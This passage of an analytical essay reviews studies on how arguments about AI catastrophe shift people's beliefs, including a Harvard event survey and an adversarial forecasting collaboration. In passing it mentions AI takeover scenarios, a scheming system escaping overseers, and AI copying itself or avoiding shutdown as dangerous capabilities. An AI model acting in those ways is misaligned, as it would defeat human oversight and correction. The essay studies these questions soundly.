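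| Group | Claims that come true | Claims that do not | Brier score if five of ten come true | Brier score if two of ten come true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reading | 60% | 50% | 0.205 | 0.232 |
| More doubtful of everything | 40% | 30% | 0.225 | 0.144 |
| Better judgement | 70% | 30% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Doubting everything makes the score slightly worse when half the claims come true but much better when only two do, even though the doubtful group still separates true claims from false ones by only 10 points. An experimenter should draw claims from both sides' forecasts, include plenty that came true and plenty that didn't, and report the two averages as well as the score. She also needs readers who don't already know the outcomes, so it would be safer to ask about events in the next six months and wait to see which happen.

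The AI Futures Project estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, though its later updates gave higher figures. The scenario reaches a progress multiplier of about 50 in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, that would take roughly 45 months, until around the end of 2028. This calculation assumes that the percentage stays constant, which is questionable because each AI system in the scenario speeds up work on the next.

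This grade can't replace a Brier score, because the project published a single story without a probability for every event. The grade measures how fast real events moved compared with the story. A reader who gave the story a 10 per cent chance of being on schedule would see the same 65 per cent as a reader who gave it a 90 per cent chance.

The authors are also grading themselves. They choose which predictions to count and how to combine them and interpret the vague ones, and their reputations depend on the result. Publishing a figure well below 100 is a point in their favour, but an outside grader using the same text might arrive at a different number. Two people with opposite views of AI could agree on the rules before looking at the outcomes, then apply the same rules to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their predictions would be harder to grade, because a forecast that change will take decades contains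 few claims that anyone can check within a year.

Even a fair grade for the 2025 predictions applies mostly to the first claim in the takeover story, that AI will greatly speed up AI research. The early predictions also tend to succeed or fail together, because faster progress would make many of them come true sooner, so ten correct answers may amount to only two or three independent tests. A reader could judge all of them correctly and still have no record of judging whether overseers would catch a scheming system.

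## What has been measured on arguments about AI catastrophe

No known trial has randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027*, a counter-scenario or both. To measure the effect of order, researchers would need at least five groups: one that reads only the takeover scenario, one that reads only the counter-scenario, two that read both in opposite orders, and one that reads neither. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d. For d = 0.2, that is 400 per group, or 2,000 people in total, most of whom would have to finish a text that takes hours to read.

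Researchers have instead tested headlines, short extracts, a public talk and a long structured debate. Their results show how much arguments about AI catastrophe change people's views, and whose views change.

### A few minutes of reading

The largest experiments used news headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. A control group saw no headlines.

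The threat headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31 points, which was not significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.25). The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, an effect some critics of takeover stories had feared.

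The rise is hard to interpret because the capability question had respondents rate how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone could finish *AI 2027* newly convinced that AI could kill everyone, without thinking it any more likely that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effect they report on beliefs about catastrophe is on the capability question.

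In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk. One was a story about people gradually losing control of AI. After about three minutes of reading, 79 per cent of participants said they had become more concerned. The story had the highest average score for self-reported change, 1.88 compared with 1.24 for an explanation of how AI systems take their goals too literally, but differences this large among the four texts could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.18).

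The pilot had no control group that read an unrelated text, and participants rated how much they had changed, so some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family.

The closest thing to a randomised test of a takeover scenario is part of a survey of 111 AI experts by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four extracts. One came from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that vividly describes a near future of very fast AI progress. Two others were by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and by Bill Joy, who warned mainly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, for comparison,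 was from a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention catastrophe.

Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but no extract had a significant effect. Field suggests that experts' worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive. But only 87 experts reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per extract. A comparison of two groups' final ratings would have a margin of error of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of 0.43 that Banas and Rains found for inoculation. The extracts also took less than five minutes to read.

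The experts' comments are more informative about resistance. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said the writer had extrapolated naively from a graph, and that doing the same with computer chips would predict impossibly small transistors. This is a rougher version of titotal's objection to the curve in *AI 2027*. Nobody had prebunked the extracts for these readers, but they already knew enough about such forecasts to argue back.

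*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment with 42 people from a Telegram channel. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Unexpectedly, the imagined crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, but 42 people are too few to show this convincingly.

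### Rival statements about jobs

Experiments on AI and employment come closer to setting two AI futures against each other. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

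In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. If the balanced statement's effect had been the average of the other two, it would have raised the share by about 2 points. The larger rise may mean that people give more weight to bad news than to good news, but the difference of about 2 points is smaller than the margin of error on each figure.

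The statements mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view. Only pessimists became less keen on intervention after reading the optimistic statement, and mostly optimists became more worried about job losses after reading either of the others. This counts against the guess that a counter-scenario would have little effect on a reader who already expects an AI takeover. People who already agreed with a statement had less room to move towards it, which may partly explain the pattern. Views on AI and jobs were also loosely held (30 per cent of answers to an open question about the subject amounted to "don't know"), whereas someone who has spent years expecting an AI takeover will have thought about it much more.

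When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the differences in demand for intervention were no longer detectable (p = 0.80). But with about 750 people per group, the margin of error would be around 5 points, so half of the pessimistic statement's effect could have persisted undetected. Each person read at most one statement, so the experiment can't show whether reading one would have weakened the effect of a second.

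Another experiment varied only the date of the forecast. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Some of the 2,440 participants were given no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the date barely affected when people expected job losses or which policies they supported. The university's account is inconsistent about worry, reporting both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly, perhaps because it was more credible.

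If readers mostly ignore dates, a critique of the 2027 date may calm them less than its writer hopes. But Menon and Zhang's participants saw a bare date in a short passage about jobs, whereas *AI 2027* leads readers to its date month by month and explains each step.

Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a newer trial that also concerns jobs, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*. They planned to show 1,500 people a video about how technology replaces workers, how it makes them more productive, or an unrelated economics topic. The registry lists no results.

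### A proposal to inoculate people against AI

None of these experiments gave people a refutation before they met an argument, so none tested inoculation. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) applies McGuire's theory to AI, but to everyday over-reliance on AI assistants, which he calls "disempowerment", rather than to catastrophe. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user's delusion, or a user may send his girlfriend messages the chatbot wrote without changing them. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, in which fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases.

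Komissarov argues that people learn how far to trust an assistant in three phases. At first they accept whatever it produces. Then one of its errors harms them, perhaps because they used a reference it invented. After that they learn to decide, task by task, whether to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert. He compares the disappointment to a weakened dose of the disease and says that instruction alone cannot replace it. In his view, simply telling students that AI systems make things up is a supportive defence, a type McGuire found to be weak.

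That comparison doesn't quite work. Telling students that AI systems make things up is closer to a warning than to a supportive defence, because it teaches them about a danger. Being fooled counts as a refutation only if a teacher explains afterwards what went wrong. Komissarov points out that his course builds a new skill rather than protecting an existing belief, so the link with McGuire is looser than the word "inoculation" suggests.

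His evidence is much weaker than his argument. He saw several groups of students become more discriminating during his courses, but he had no comparison group or formal test, and he calls the idea empirically untested. He also noticed the connection with inoculation theory only after designing the course. Testing the idea is still reasonable, and easier than testing a prebunk of *AI 2027*, because a teacher can check whether a reference exists.

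### An hour at Harvard

The best data on how people respond to a full argument for AI catastrophe come from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

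*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys that asked people, before and after the event, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

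About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent and the median from 50 to 70. Most (54) gave the same estimate both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

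The shift depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard or read about the argument.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The correlation between familiarity and the change in estimate was −0.38, which is unlikely to be chance. The fall among experts may be chance, because it depends on two people. If each moved down one range in the middle of the scale, a drop of 20 points, that alone would lower the average of ten people by 4 points.

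Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the counterarguments, including the one about human writing. Two people are weak evidence for this explanation, but if it is right, those two people changed their minds in response to the other side of the conversation rather than resisting persuasion.

### Why familiar people moved less

The table is consistent with inoculation, but also with several other explanations. On the inoculation account, many of the familiar attendees were ready for Soares's full case because they had presumably already met weaker versions of the argument, along with replies to them.

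One possible explanation is that earlier exposure had already persuaded the more familiar participants, so the talk had no further effect on them. If so, they should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, but Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity and starting estimates. Only after the talk did the more familiar participants give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25).

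That weakens the "already persuaded" account without ruling it out, because the audience chose to come. Someone who knows little about AI risk but attends an evening talk on a book with this title is probably more worried than most newcomers. People who know the subject well might attend out of professional interest or to disagree. These differences could hide a real effect of earlier exposure. The audience was unusual, with a median estimate of 50 per cent before the talk, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' question, however, did not assume that companies proceed unimpeded.

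People familiar with the arguments may also have more to weigh a new one against, which would make their estimates move less even if they were neither inoculated nor stubborn. As a crude model, suppose a person's estimate is the share of the arguments she knows that point towards catastrophe. A newcomer who knows one argument on each side and an experienced person who knows ten on each side both start at 50 per cent. After hearing one new argument for catastrophe, the newcomer moves to 2 out of 3, or 67 per cent, and the experienced person to 11 out of 21, or 52 per cent. If the experienced person had already counted that argument, she should not move at all.

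I find this account the most natural because it explains both the equal starting points and the unequal shifts. If it is right, familiar people should also have been surer of their estimates before the talk, but the paper gives starting confidence only for the whole audience, so we can't check this from the paper. If the inoculation account is right, familiar people should have argued back more in their heads, which the survey did not measure.

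Pressure to agree could produce a similar pattern. People who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour that AI will probably kill everyone may feel they ought to give a higher number, and newcomers with no settled view have the least reason to resist. The survey's anonymity reduces this pressure but does not remove it.

Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had known before it, so the talk may have affected their answers. People who found it a revelation might have decided that they had known only a little, and those it didn't impress might have felt that they already knew it all. The gradient could then come partly from how people remembered their earlier knowledge.

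The rise in confidence was also largest among newcomers, at 0.80 points, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people updated their beliefs. Perhaps they did, but an unsound argument can also make people more confident. The survey does not show whether the newcomers' new estimates were better than their old ones, and it is slightly worrying that the people who knew least became so much more confident after an hour on a hard and disputed question.

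The study had no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. The researchers were also the speaker and the moderator. They acknowledge most of the other weaknesses, but an independent team should repeat the survey, preferably with a critic as the main speaker at some events. If people already familiar with the subject also changed their views less after hearing the critic, a general effect of knowledge would explain the results better than inoculation against one side.

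Among the experts in Field's survey, unlike in the Harvard audience, familiarity went with greater concern. Field asked how well they knew terms from AI safety, such as "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew this term at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. In the whole sample, 35 per cent agreed, so the statement is not generally accepted among experts.

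The strongest correlation between familiarity and belief was −0.30, between agreement that we can always turn AI off and knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share certain subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in answers. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew the idea at least fairly well. (The abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, which understates how many had.)

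Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, and suggests that the public mostly hears cartoonish versions of the argument, such as the *Terminator* films. This is close to Scott Alexander's worry about weak arguments that people meet by accident, but the survey did not ask which versions people had heard. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to learn its vocabulary. About ten participants were safety researchers, who are likely to be both familiar and worried, and they could account for part of the correlation.

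### Eight weeks of argument

If ignorance explained most scepticism about takeover, sceptics who studied the arguments for long enough should become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something like this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

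In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

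Nearly all the movement in percentage points was on the concerned side, but the two groups' odds changed by more similar proportions. The sceptics' odds rose by a fifth, from 1:999 to about 1:832, and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times as high at the end. Many participants also said that arguments from the project were not what had changed their estimates.

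This was not mainly due to a lack of understanding. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the forum where it published the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

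The participants had also signed up as people who disagreed strongly, so they were probably hard to persuade. Still, an earlier and larger tournament by the same institute had a similar result. Experts on AI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the two groups converged little. In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents seldom give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent reported a change of belief on one side or the other, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

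Both groups named evidence that would change their minds, which suggests that this strong resistance was not just entrenchment, because entrenched people find it hard to name such evidence. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would shift their views, though theoretical arguments had not. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a demonstration.

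Even so, the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Much of the disagreement concerns what happens after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of some severe harm from AI in that time, such as a major fall in population or extinction, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

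The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and *AI 2027* is one of those. Another commenter replied that people who predict a break with history have to argue in many steps, while their opponents can point to the past. That is fair, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

Rosenberg, who worked on the original project, returned to it in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). There is no known second round with the same participants, though most of their forecasting questions will have answers by 2030.

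The project also found that a highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. For readers like these, a counter-scenario's arguments may matter less than whether people they respect find it convincing. An experiment that gives strangers two texts in random order would not measure that influence.
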